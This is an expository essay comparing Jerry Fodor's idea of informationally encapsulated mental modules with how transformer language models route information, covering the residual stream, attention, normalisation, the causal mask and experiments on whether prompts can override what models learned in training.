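# Whether Transformer Components Can Be Informationally Encapsulated

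## What Fodor meant by encapsulation, and how a transformer passes information

A mental process is informationally encapsulated if it can use only its inputs and the information stored inside it, and nothing else the person knows. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea prominent in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. Fodor wrote about human minds, but one can also ask whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has any part that the rest of what the model has learned or read cannot influence.

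The standard example of encapsulation in people is a drawing that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer. Someone who measures the lines and learns that they are equal still sees one as longer. Fodor (1985) points out in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* that wanting the illusion to go away does not make it go away either. So the part of vision that estimates length seems to lack access to at least some of what a person believes and wants.

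### Inference without access to everything

By the time Fodor wrote, most psychologists accepted that perception involves inference. The light reaching the eye fits many possible scenes, so the visual system has to add information of its own to settle on one. Many psychologists concluded that perception draws on whatever the perceiver knows or expects. Fodor thought this conflated whether a process makes inferences with what information it can use as premises.

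Fodor used the blink reflex to distinguish whether a process involves inference from whether it depends on a person's beliefs. If an old friend who you are certain would never hurt you jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink anyway. The reflex involves no inference and is unaffected by what you believe about your friend. Choosing a chess move does involve inference, and it depends on the player's beliefs about the position and the opponent, and on whether the player is trying to win. In Fodor's account, perception involves inference, as choosing a chess move does, but most beliefs don't affect it, just as they don't affect blinking.

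That leaves three possible designs. Perception might have access to none of the mind's background information, some of it, or all of it. Inferences need premises, which rules out the first design, and the persistence of illusions is evidence against the third. Fodor called the second a module and compared it to a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use only its current input and that database, and it cannot get other information that the rest of the mind has. This restriction has to come from the mind's architecture, which makes it fairly rigid and permanent, so merely failing to think of a relevant fact does not count as encapsulation.

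Encapsulation comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) says a system is encapsulated to the extent that, while processing its inputs, it cannot access information stored elsewhere. Information that the system looks up while processing does not count as input. Otherwise every system would count as encapsulated, because anything it consulted would become an input. Fodor's example was a parser, the mechanism that recovers the structure of a spoken sentence. It may use only the sound and its stored grammar of the language.

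### The nine marks, and why this one comes first

Informational encapsulation is one of nine marks by which Fodor recognised a module. A module also deals with a narrow subject matter, such as faces or sentence structure. The right stimulus triggers it whether or not the person wants it to run. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It is fast, which for Fodor meant roughly half a second or less. Its outputs are "shallow", meaning that they take little computation and are fairly general. For example, visual recognition might output DOG but not PROTON. A module has a fixed place in the brain's circuitry and develops in children on a characteristic schedule. It also breaks down in characteristic ways, as when brain damage takes away face recognition but leaves other vision intact.

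A system counts as modular if it has most of the nine features to an appreciable degree. Encapsulation matters most because it helps explain several of the others. A process that can draw on only a small store of information has less to search, so it tends to be fast, use little computation and produce shallow outputs. A process that has no access to the person's wishes will run regardless of them.

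Fodor had other reasons to care about encapsulation. An animal that saw what it hoped or expected to see would not live long, so there is an evolutionary case for perception that is unaffected by wishes or expectations. Encapsulated systems are also easier to study, because a psychologist can make progress on one without a theory of the whole mind. Fodor also intensely disliked relativism. If beliefs thoroughly shaped perception, people with different theories would see different things and could not settle their disagreements by looking.

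### Mandatory operation and cognitive impenetrability

Two properties sit so close to encapsulation that people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

A process is mandatory if the right stimulus starts it and it then runs to completion, whatever the person wants. For example, native speakers of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise, even if they try. A mandatory process need not be encapsulated, because it could start automatically and then draw on everything the person knows.

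Cognitive impenetrability, a term from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, concerns beliefs and goals in particular. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), he defined a system as penetrable if the function it computes is sensitive, "in a semantically coherent way", to the organism's goals and beliefs. Learning a new fact may change someone's crossword answers in a way that makes sense given that fact, which counts as penetration. Attending to the left half of a picture may also change what someone sees, but Pylyshyn did not count this as penetration because the change has no logical connection to the content of any belief. He argued that knowledge affects vision only before early vision, by directing attention, and after it, when the person identifies the object.

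An encapsulated process is also impenetrable, because beliefs are one kind of outside information, but an impenetrable process may not be encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a film of a mouth forming "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba" hear "da", so hearing speech evidently uses information from the eyes. It could still be unaffected by the listener's beliefs, which would make it impenetrable but not encapsulated.

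The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a possible objection to using the McGurk effect as evidence against encapsulation. If speech perception is a single system that takes both sound and sight as inputs, then the visual information is one of its ordinary inputs, and the effect is no evidence against encapsulation. Whether the effect counts against encapsulation therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Philosophers still dispute how encapsulation and impenetrability relate, partly because such boundaries are hard to draw without begging the question.

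### Is human perception encapsulated?

Psychologists have not settled whether even Fodor's favourite cases are encapsulated. Fodor set three conditions for a real counterexample. First, the experiment has to show an influence from outside the module's own database. Showing that people recognise words more easily than non-words does not count, because a language module would contain a vocabulary. Second, the influence has to act on perception itself and not on a later judgement. Third, it has to act on the system that normally handles the input, not on a backup that takes over when the signal is poor.

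One awkward result for Fodor comes from sentences in which a cough (marked *) replaces a speech sound. Listeners hear "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the *eel is on the orange". Both words are in the vocabulary, so the vocabulary alone cannot explain the choice, and the meaning of the rest of the sentence seems to determine it. A defender of modules can still say that the context biases the listener's guess without changing what they hear, or that a degraded signal such as a cough triggers a backup process.

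In the 1960s the psychologist Marshall Segall and two colleagues reported that the strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varied greatly between societies, and that some hunter-gatherers in southern Africa barely saw it. Even if true, this would not have refuted Fodor. By encapsulation he meant that present beliefs can't alter how the lines look now, which could hold even if years of experience shape how vision develops. The finding also looks weak. Amir and Firestone (2025) re-examined the original data in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* and found the evidence for cultural variation highly inconsistent. They also collected results that are hard to reconcile with a cultural origin: other animals are subject to the illusion, it works without straight lines, and people born blind experience it once they gain sight.

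### Central systems

Fodor thought only part of the mind was modular. Modules for perception and language pass their outputs to what he called central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. He argued that these central systems cannot be encapsulated.

Fodor held that deciding what to believe is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may, in principle, bear on anything else they are trying to decide. Someone working out what made a noise outside the window could not list in advance which facts would be relevant. It might matter that the neighbours are away, that a storm is coming, or that the bins are collected that day. Fodor's own example was that botany could constrain astronomy if someone found the connection. He also held that belief is "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. Quine, meaning that how well a belief stands up depends on features of the whole system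 of beliefs, such as how simple the system is when it includes that belief. A process whose answer can depend on any belief, or on all of them together, cannot run on a restricted database, so central systems are not encapsulated and are not modules in Fodor's sense.

Later writers, especially Peter Carruthers, have defended modules in central thought by allowing a module to use some outside information as long as it cannot use all of it. This is a weaker property than the one Fodor meant. Fodor was pessimistic about studying central systems, and wrote that the more global a process is, the less anybody understands it.

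### A sentence through a transformer

A language model given the text "The keys to the cabinet" has to predict what comes next. The verb must be plural, such as "are", to agree with "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each word here is one token, which gives five positions. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers learned in training. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as a point or direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage the vector at "cabinet" holds little more than the identity of the word, and nothing in it reflects that "keys" came earlier.

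From here on the model keeps one running vector at each position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers communicate through it. The layers come in blocks, and each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. If x(l) is the vector at some position as it enters block l, then

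x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward layer comes second, so its input already includes what the attention layer added. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

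Before each layer reads from the stream, the model makes a copy of the vector and rescales it to a standard size, leaving the stream itself unscaled. The model normalises once more before the prediction. For many purposes, researchers can fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights, but they cannot fold in the scaling factor, because it depends on the whole vector. A large addition anywhere in the stream therefore slightly changes the size of what every later layer receives.

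Information moves between positions only in the attention layer. This layer consists of attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "cabinet", a head computes the dot product of the query from "cabinet" with the key at each position up to and including "cabinet". The dot product is a single number that is high when the query and key match. The head then turns these scores into weights that add up to one by applying softmax, a function that exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

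Suppose that in one head the scores for the five words are 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.78 for "keys", 0.11 for "cabinet" and 0.04 for each of the other three. The head multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results, so the sum consists mostly of the value from "keys". A fourth matrix converts this sum into a vector of the right length, which the head adds to the stream at "cabinet". If the value from "keys" encodes that the word is plural, the position of "cabinet" now carries that information too.

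Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separate things. Its queries and keys determine which positions information comes from, while its value and output matrices determine what information moves and in what form it arrives. A head's queries, keys and values often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the residual stream.

The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, and applies a simple non-linear function to each number. The units that hold these numbers are the model's neurons. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream, and the layer adds it to the stream.

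The model repeats this in every layer, and GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 of them. After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the last position, normalises it and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the earlier layers have worked correctly, "are" gets a much higher probability than "is". The system picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts on the next one. Training fixes all the matrices beforehand, so only the vectors in the stream change while the model processes a text.

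### How researchers test what a part does

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and seeing what the model can no longer do. A researcher might set one head's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts, and then check whether the model still prefers "are" to "is". If the preference mostly disappears, the head was contributing to it.

In activation patching, a researcher might run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", then copy one head's output from the first run into the second, changing nothing else. If the prediction shifts from "is" towards "are", that head's output carries information about grammatical number that the later layers use.

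### Why the two pictures seem to conflict

It is hard to see where one of Fodor's modules would fit in a transformer. Certain information cannot reach a module, but a transformer sends nearly everything through one channel, the residual stream. If the prompt had opened with an instruction to use bad grammar on purpose, or with a story about who owns the cabinet, attention heads could have copied any of that to the position of "cabinet" and added it to the same vector from which the agreement head computes its query. The stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, it has received the output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

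Fodor also divides the mind into perceptual systems, which work in isolation, and central thought, which receives their results. A transformer's blocks all have the same design, which does not reserve some for perception and others for belief. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, compares language models with a theory of the brain that includes encapsulated processors, and finds "no obviously separable input processors" in the models.

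The same description also includes details that favor encapsulation. A head with 64 dimensions reads only a small part of a stream that may have thousands, and layers can write to separate subspaces (sets of directions in the stream) and so not interact. Fodor's definition concerns what a process can use, but the update equation specifies only what each layer receives, not how much of it a trained head or neuron can respond to.

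## The view that context can reach every component

Global penetrability is the view that no part of a transformer is closed to the context. On this view, any trained attention head or neuron could respond to anything in the residual stream it reads, so an instruction, a definition or a story from pages earlier could change what it does. Few researchers have argued for this in Fodor's terms. The case for it rests on how a transformer is wired and on experiments in which a prompt overrides something the model learned in training.

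### The argument from connectivity

The architectural argument has four steps.

1. A component's input at a given position is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier layers have added at that position.
2. Those earlier layers include attention layers, whose heads add mixtures of information from every position so far.
3. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so in standard attention every earlier token has some share in each mixture, however small.
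4. Any component after the first attention layer can therefore, in principle, depend on any earlier token.

In "The keys to the cabinet", a feed-forward neuron in the first block can respond to "keys" while processing only the position of "cabinet". The attention layer runs first, and may add to that position a vector that comes mostly from "keys".

Context can also pass directly between distant layers. Elhage and colleagues multiply the matrix one layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. The product, which they call "virtual weights", describes a direct connection between the two layers, however many others lie between them. If a head in layer 2 picks up an instruction to use bad grammar, every later layer has a potential connection to that head, and training determines how strong each connection is.

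One route through a transformer bypasses the context by going directly from a token's embedding to the prediction. A model with no layers would have only this route, so the best it could do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every transformer contains the route because the original embedding stays in the sum to which each layer adds its output. But the route contains no heads or neurons, so it is not an example of an encapsulated component.

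Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts give different vectors at the last position with probability one, even when a single vector has to represent thousands of tokens. The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because a transformer's operations are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that random starting weights have zero probability of falling in it. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different vectors, for instance when an attention head attends to the first token where the prompts differ. The proof then shows that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not move the weights into that set.

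They also compared 100,000 real prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found no two with the same vector. Their algorithm recovered all of the 20-token test prompts exactly from the vectors at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019.

So the context affects the vectors, but the effect can be small. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of vectors was only 0.001 apart. The theorem guarantees that the vectors differ, but a component may still be too insensitive to respond to the difference.

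### Prompts that override learned associations

People still see the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal when they know the lines are equal. A comparable test for a language model is to contradict something it learned in training and see whether its answers change.

Jerry Wei and colleagues ran an influential early version in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They showed models examples of a classification task with the labels swapped, so that enthusiastic film reviews were labelled "negative" and hostile ones "positive". The models were given 16 examples per class, then labelled 100 new items from each of six datasets. The researchers scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual accuracy, one that guessed would score 50%, and one that followed the swapped labels perfectly would score close to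 zero.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels in its examples to 22.5% with swapped ones. Small models hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models got no lower than chance. Scoring below chance matters because Pylyshyn requires an influence to be semantically coherent. Contradictory examples might only disrupt a model, but that would push its accuracy towards 50%. To score far below that, its answers have to follow the swapped labels.

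Training mattered as well as size. Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31%, but the Flan-PaLM versions, which had extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell below chance.

Small open models still do poorly on this test. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight of them, with 1 to 12 billion parameters and at most eight examples, and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. The paper's headline result, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is no evidence either way, because the measure counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which is impossible. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the swapped label to about 52% of film reviews. But its accuracy on one set of reviews was 92.5% after eight correct examples and 47.4% after eight swapped ones, whereas a classifier that couldn't see the examples would have scored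 the same both times. The examples clearly affected the model's answers, though a score this close to chance can't show that it used them coherently.

Newer and larger models follow context that contradicts what they learned much more readily, at least on facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about things like who directed a film or wrote a book. One sentence before each question asserted a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

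Some of these facts were obscure, and a model that never learned who directed a film has no stored answer for the false sentence to override. On the best-known third of the questions, which is a fairer test, four of the five models still followed the false sentence at least 94% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick did so 72% of the time.

Models resisted contradictions more after giving their own answer. When Claude and GPT-5.5 answered first and met the contradiction in a later message, they followed it about 85% and 84% of the time, and all five models held on to famous facts more than obscure ones. The model's earlier answer is also part of the context, so this resistance does not by itself show a limit on what context can do. Instructions also made a large difference. The models almost always followed the false sentence when told to rely only on the document, but when told to use their own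 knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The question and the false sentence were the same in both cases, so the instruction determined which source the answer came from.

An association can still affect a model's output after context overrides it. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Wang told Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, that "doctor" means "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The model followed the new definition, making "forest" about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". But when Wang gave the same definition to "class", which has no special link to hospitals, the ratio was about 19 million.

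This was an extreme item. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the old association reduced the ratio by a factor of roughly 4 to 15, depending on the model, and the average effect went in the same direction in all 11 models. Global penetrability is compatible with this, since it requires only that context can influence a process, not that context erases everything the process learned before.

### Changes inside the model

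A model's answers could change at the last step while every earlier step ran as usual. Ruling this out requires looking at the internal vectors.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned familiar words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to random squares of a grid. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of words produced by wandering from square to neighbouring square, without showing it the grid. To see whether the model's vectors came to reflect the layout, they calculated

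E = Σ A(i,j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖²

where h(i) is the model's average vector for word i, and A(i,j) is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 if they are not. The sum runs over all pairs of words, so E is low when neighbouring words have similar vectors. E fell as the list grew longer. It reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting which words could come next. A plot of the vectors showed a recognisable grid.

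The effect of context varied with depth. In a version that used a ring instead of the grid, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring. The usual order of the days of the week persisted more strongly. When the ring put them in a scrambled order, the Monday-to-Sunday circle still accounted for the two main directions of variation, and the new order appeared in the next two. Even so, the model predicted the scrambled order well with enough context.

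Ordinary conversation can have similar effects. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers, its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than true ones.

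That direction might have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than truth itself. So the researchers added opposite-day examples and fitted a new direction to mark true answers whichever way the model was meant to respond. Even this direction reversed for some questions over a longer conversation. After a discussion of the model's own consciousness, for example, the claim that it has subjective experiences moved to the "factual" side. The reversal appeared from about a third of the way through the network onwards. When the model played both sides of an argument about consciousness, the direction flipped back and forth with the role.

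General science questions mostly kept their positions along these directions, but this does not show encapsulation, because a conversation about consciousness gives no reason to change an answer about whether sound travels through a vacuum. The effect was much weaker when the context was plainly fiction, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed little. Lampinen and colleagues also caution that they measured the vectors after the answer, so they did not establish that these directions cause the answers.

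### Synergy in the middle layers

If deeper layers adopt new meanings more readily than early ones, a component's openness to context may depend on its depth in the network. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) offer a different kind of evidence about depth in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, which examines how attention heads in different layers combine information.

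Their method divides up what two sources reveal about a target. Information is redundant if either source provides it alone, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. Toss two coins, and let the target be whether they match. One coin tells you nothing about the target, but both together settle it, so all the information is synergistic. If X1 and X2 are the sources and Y is the target, the total information divides as

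I(Y; X1, X2) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

The researchers had models write 100-token responses to prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to imagining life underwater. At each token, they recorded the size of every head's output as a single number. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two numbers together carried from one token to the next, and how much of it was synergistic or redundant. They averaged these estimates over pairs to rank the heads.

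Middle layers were relatively synergistic, and early and late layers were relatively redundant. The pattern held across models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It also appeared in a DeepSeek model, where the researchers measured "experts", feed-forward blocks that the model uses selectively, instead of heads. In saved copies of Pythia-1B from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually. Ablating the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than ablating heads in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered the models' scores on a set of mathematics problems more than adding noise to redundant or random heads.

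These measurements of synergy and redundancy can't show whether a component is encapsulated, so they don't support mapping the result onto Fodor's scheme, with closed systems at the edges and an open central system in the middle. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the result with the brain, where sensory and motor areas are more redundant, but they make no claim about encapsulation. An encapsulated system can still be synergistic. Fodor's parser, for example, combines sound with a stored grammar, and may get from the two together what neither gives alone. Two heads that are open to context could also be redundant, carrying the same information because both read the same instruction.

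The measure is also limited because it uses only the size of a head's output, not its content, and leaves out the ordinary feed-forward layers. Its ranks are relative, so some layers would rank as the most redundant even if context could reach every layer. A test of penetrability would hold a head's usual stimulus fixed, change an instruction or a fact elsewhere in the context, and check whether the head responds differently. This study did not run such a test. It does show that heads in the middle layers depend on one another in ways that affect performance, which would be expected if context reaches them, but also if they were parts of one large module.

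### Isotropic and Quinean processes

Fodor argued that some systems must be open, because no encapsulated system could decide what to believe. He held that such decisions are isotropic (anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant) and Quinean (the answer can depend on all of the person's beliefs together).

Fodor reasoned from the task to what the architecture must be like, while the connectivity argument reasons from the architecture only to what is possible. The two arguments complement each other fairly well for isotropy, at least over the context. A head has no fixed list of earlier tokens it may draw on; it computes the match afresh each time. This flexibility is also useful because predicting text is open-ended. The right word on page 40 of a contract may depend on a definition on page 2, and training rewards a model for finding that definition.

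The comparison with Fodor's isotropy is weaker for what the model learned in training. Much of that knowledge is stored in the weights of particular layers, and a component in layer 5 has no access to a fact that neurons in layer 30 supply, at least until the model outputs that fact as text and processes it as input. Isotropy covers everything a person knows, so a transformer that can use all of its context still doesn't meet Fodor's definition.

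Quinean processes are an even harder case, because a component may receive input from every token without measuring any property of the tokens as a whole. Softmax does make each position's weight depend on the scores of all the others, but judging whether a hypothesis makes a whole theory simpler takes much more than that. A model might make such a judgment through many components and many written steps of reasoning. The fact that a single head or neuron can receive input from every token is no reason to think that it does so alone.

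According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor also expected that when every process can reach all the data, brain regions would show little division of labour. An untrained transformer looks like this because every block has the same design, but the synergy results show that labour is divided in a trained one. Either training has restricted what reaches the different layers, or parts can come to do different jobs while still having access to the same information.

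### Being able to depend on something and depending on it

A path from an earlier token to a component doesn't guarantee that information from that token affects the component's output, because the component's weights may discard the directions that carry the information.

Models do sometimes fail to use information that they encode. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) added a puzzle to the task of words on a hidden grid. After the long list of words, the model saw a few examples of a rule, such as "go from each word to the one two squares below it", and had to apply the rule to a new word. Open models encoded the grid in their vectors but mostly failed the puzzle, with accuracy of about 40% even on a four-by-four grid. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a researcher can read them off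 but the model does not use them for the new task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

The override experiments leave a similar gap because they test whole models. To label every enthusiastic review "negative", a model still has to recognise which reviews are enthusiastic. The component that recognises them could work as usual while a later one swaps the labels. Similarly, a model that repeats a false sentence about a film's director may still have retrieved the right name before answering. These experiments show that context can affect some component between the prompt and the answer, but they cannot show that it can affect every component.

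The best reply is that encapsulation concerns information a process cannot use. Fodor did not count merely failing to think of a relevant fact as encapsulation, and the philosopher Richard Samuels similarly points out that a system can have unlimited access to a database and still search only a little of it. In the grid puzzle, when the prompt spelled out each word's coordinates, some of the open models got more than 75% on the small grid, and the Gemini models got nearly everything right. The information could reach the process that applied the rule if it came in a usable form. A defender of global penetrability can therefore accept any number of cases in which a component ignores the context, and ask for evidence that no context would have affected it.

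The problem with that reply is that the weights are fixed once training ends, so either some possible context would change what a given head does with its usual stimulus or none would. If none would, the head is encapsulated, even if the architecture allows context to affect it.

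## The view that training can build barriers

The case for expecting some heads to be encapsulated starts with the weights, which determine which parts of the residual stream affect a component. Training sets the weights, so it could close a component off from most of the information in the stream. The researchers whose results support this view mostly had other aims, such as making models easier to understand or removing dangerous knowledge from them. Applying their results to Fodor's question is a further step that they did not take.

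### How a head ignores most of the stream

In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64. To compute a query, the head multiplies the stream vector by a matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns. At most 64 independent directions in the stream can affect the result, so at least 704 have no effect on it. If x is the stream vector, W is the reading matrix and n is anything that lies wholly in the ignored directions, then

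W(x + n) = Wx + Wn = Wx

because Wn is zero. Suppose a head in layer 3 picks up an instruction to use bad grammar and writes it to the stream in directions that the agreement head in layer 8 ignores. The instruction is now part of the vector that the agreement head receives, but apart from one effect of normalisation, the agreement head computes exactly what it would have computed without it.

A head's matrices for queries, keys and values may ignore different directions. Together they read at most 192 directions, which leaves at least 576 that don't affect the head. A single neuron's input is one weighted sum of the 768 coordinates, so it responds to only one direction. The stream also seems to have room for components to use separate dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions,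 which leaves the rest free for other layers.

However, even a neuron that reads a single number is open to the whole context if earlier components let the whole context affect that number. The agreement head is closed to the instruction only if every component the instruction affects keeps its influence out of the directions the head reads. That includes indirect influence, since a neuron in layer 5 could read the instruction from one direction and write something that depends on it to a direction the head reads.

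Someone who believes in barriers can accept some of these indirect effects. Suppose the text introduces The Keys as a band, and an earlier component therefore marks "keys" as singular. The agreement head then copies "singular" to the position of the verb. It performs its usual operation on a different input, much as the visual system does when someone redraws the fins in the Müller-Lyer figure. As with the McGurk effect, whether this counts against encapsulation depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

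### What normalisation lets through

The exception is the rescaling before each layer reads the stream. In root-mean-square normalisation, a common version, the model divides every coordinate by the square root of the average of the squared coordinates.

Suppose a stream has only four dimensions and holds (3, 4, 0, 0), and a head reads the first two. The mean of the squares is 6.25, and normalisation divides each coordinate by its square root, 2.5, so the head reads (1.2, 1.6). If another component then adds 5 to the third coordinate, which the head ignores, the mean square rises to 12.5 and its root to about 3.54. The head now reads about (0.85, 1.13), which has the same direction as before but 71% of the strength. Normalisation has leaked a change in scale but no content, since the head would have read the same two numbers if the 5 had been added to the fourth coordinate instead, or if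 it had been −5.

A change of gain can still matter. In the earlier example of "The keys to the cabinet", a head's scores for the five words were 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1. If the query from "cabinet" shrinks to 71% of its size, every score shrinks by the same factor, so the words keep their ranking, but the weight on "keys" falls from 0.78 to 0.62. If the extra material sits at the position of "keys" instead, only the key from "keys" shrinks, and a word with nearly the same score could then score higher. Neurons also often have something like a threshold, so one that needs an input of 1 would stop responding if its input shrank from 1.2 to 0.85.

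GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This step is fixed and linear, so it changes only which directions have no effect on the head.

Some components in trained models change only the gain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined how the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small reads the stream. This matrix turns 768 dimensions into scores for 50,257 tokens, so it could preserve every direction, yet about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the scores. Some neurons in the last layer have large output weights and write almost entirely in those directions. They lengthen the vector, so the final normalisation shrinks all the scores and the model becomes less confident.

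To check this, the researchers set each of six such neurons to its average activity and measured how much the model's error changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation scale held fixed. This removed most of the effect for some of the six, but made no significant difference for 100 neurons chosen at random. In Llama 2 7B, similar neurons changed the model's confidence but rarely changed which token it rated most likely.

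The gain effect is substantial across the model as a whole. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each head in GPT-2 Small directly contributes to the final scores. Treating the scale as fixed produced errors about half as large as the contributions.

But a transformer can do without this channel. In all four sizes of GPT-2, Baroni and colleagues replaced the varying scale with a constant, one layer at a time, and trained the model a little after each replacement so that it could recover. On a filtered collection of texts, the models' average error (cross-entropy loss) rose by only 0.03 to 0.10, although the largest model did extremely badly on a few texts that the filter had removed. The confidence neurons then had no effect. More training did not close the remaining gap, so normalisation seems to help a little.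 Someone who wanted to build a fully closed component could still remove normalisation with a small loss in performance, at least in models of this size.

### Barriers in the wiring

Some barriers exist in every standard language model before training starts.

Tokenisation and the first embedding are completely closed to what a passage means. The tokeniser splits text by fixed rules, and no instruction in the text can make it split a word differently. The first embedding is a lookup in a table, so "bank" gets the same initial vector whether the passage is about rivers or money. But these steps are poor candidates for modules in Fodor's sense, because looking up a row in a table, like a blink reflex and unlike vision, involves no inference.

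The order of the layers is a more interesting barrier. Layer 5 has no access to what layer 30 computes until the model writes it out as text. This remains true at later positions in the text, because the attention heads in layer 5 read earlier positions only as they were when they entered layer 5. Suppose that by layer 30, at the end of page one of a detective story, a model has inferred that the butler is lying. A hundred pages later, layer 5 can still read only the words on which that conclusion was based.

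*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes a related difference from the brain. The information sharing it documents in a model happens in one forward pass, without the recurrent loops that carry signals back to earlier stages in a brain. Early layers therefore have no access to the results of later ones, much as Fodor thought perception has no access to belief. They can still use the context, because their attention heads can read any earlier token directly.

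The causal mask is a third barrier. When a head computes its scores, the software sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, and softmax turns this into a weight of exactly zero. Designers include the mask because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token. The mask also prevents later words from changing how the model processes earlier ones. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), it biases attention towards earlier positions, although the early words of a sentence carry no more meaning than the late ones.

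### What the causal mask costs

People notice this barrier mainly when the order of a prompt affects the answer. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about short passages. The models averaged 69.3% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the options, and 54.5% when the same content was given with the passage moved to the end.

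Ok and Lee tested two other explanations. One was that the models were less used to the reversed order, but showing them five examples of it added only about 3 points. The other was that the models lost the options while processing the passage, but they had no trouble repeating them. The comparison with other architectures is stronger evidence that the mask causes the gap. Models such as BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, showed almost no gap. When Ok and Lee deleted the passage from the reversed prompts, accuracy barely changed, so the passage had been contributing little to the models' accuracy.

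The models did so badly because the vectors they had already built for the options could contain nothing about the passage. The last position in the prompt can read both the options and the passage, but it had to do the whole comparison in a single pass.

In one experiment, the researchers copied vectors for the options from a run in which the passage came first into a run in which it came last, and accuracy rose by 6 points. In another, they put the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. That is 12 points lower than when the passage came last, even though the options can't attend to the passage in that case either. Blocking attention must have disrupted the models in some other way, so the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much the causal mask reduces accuracy.

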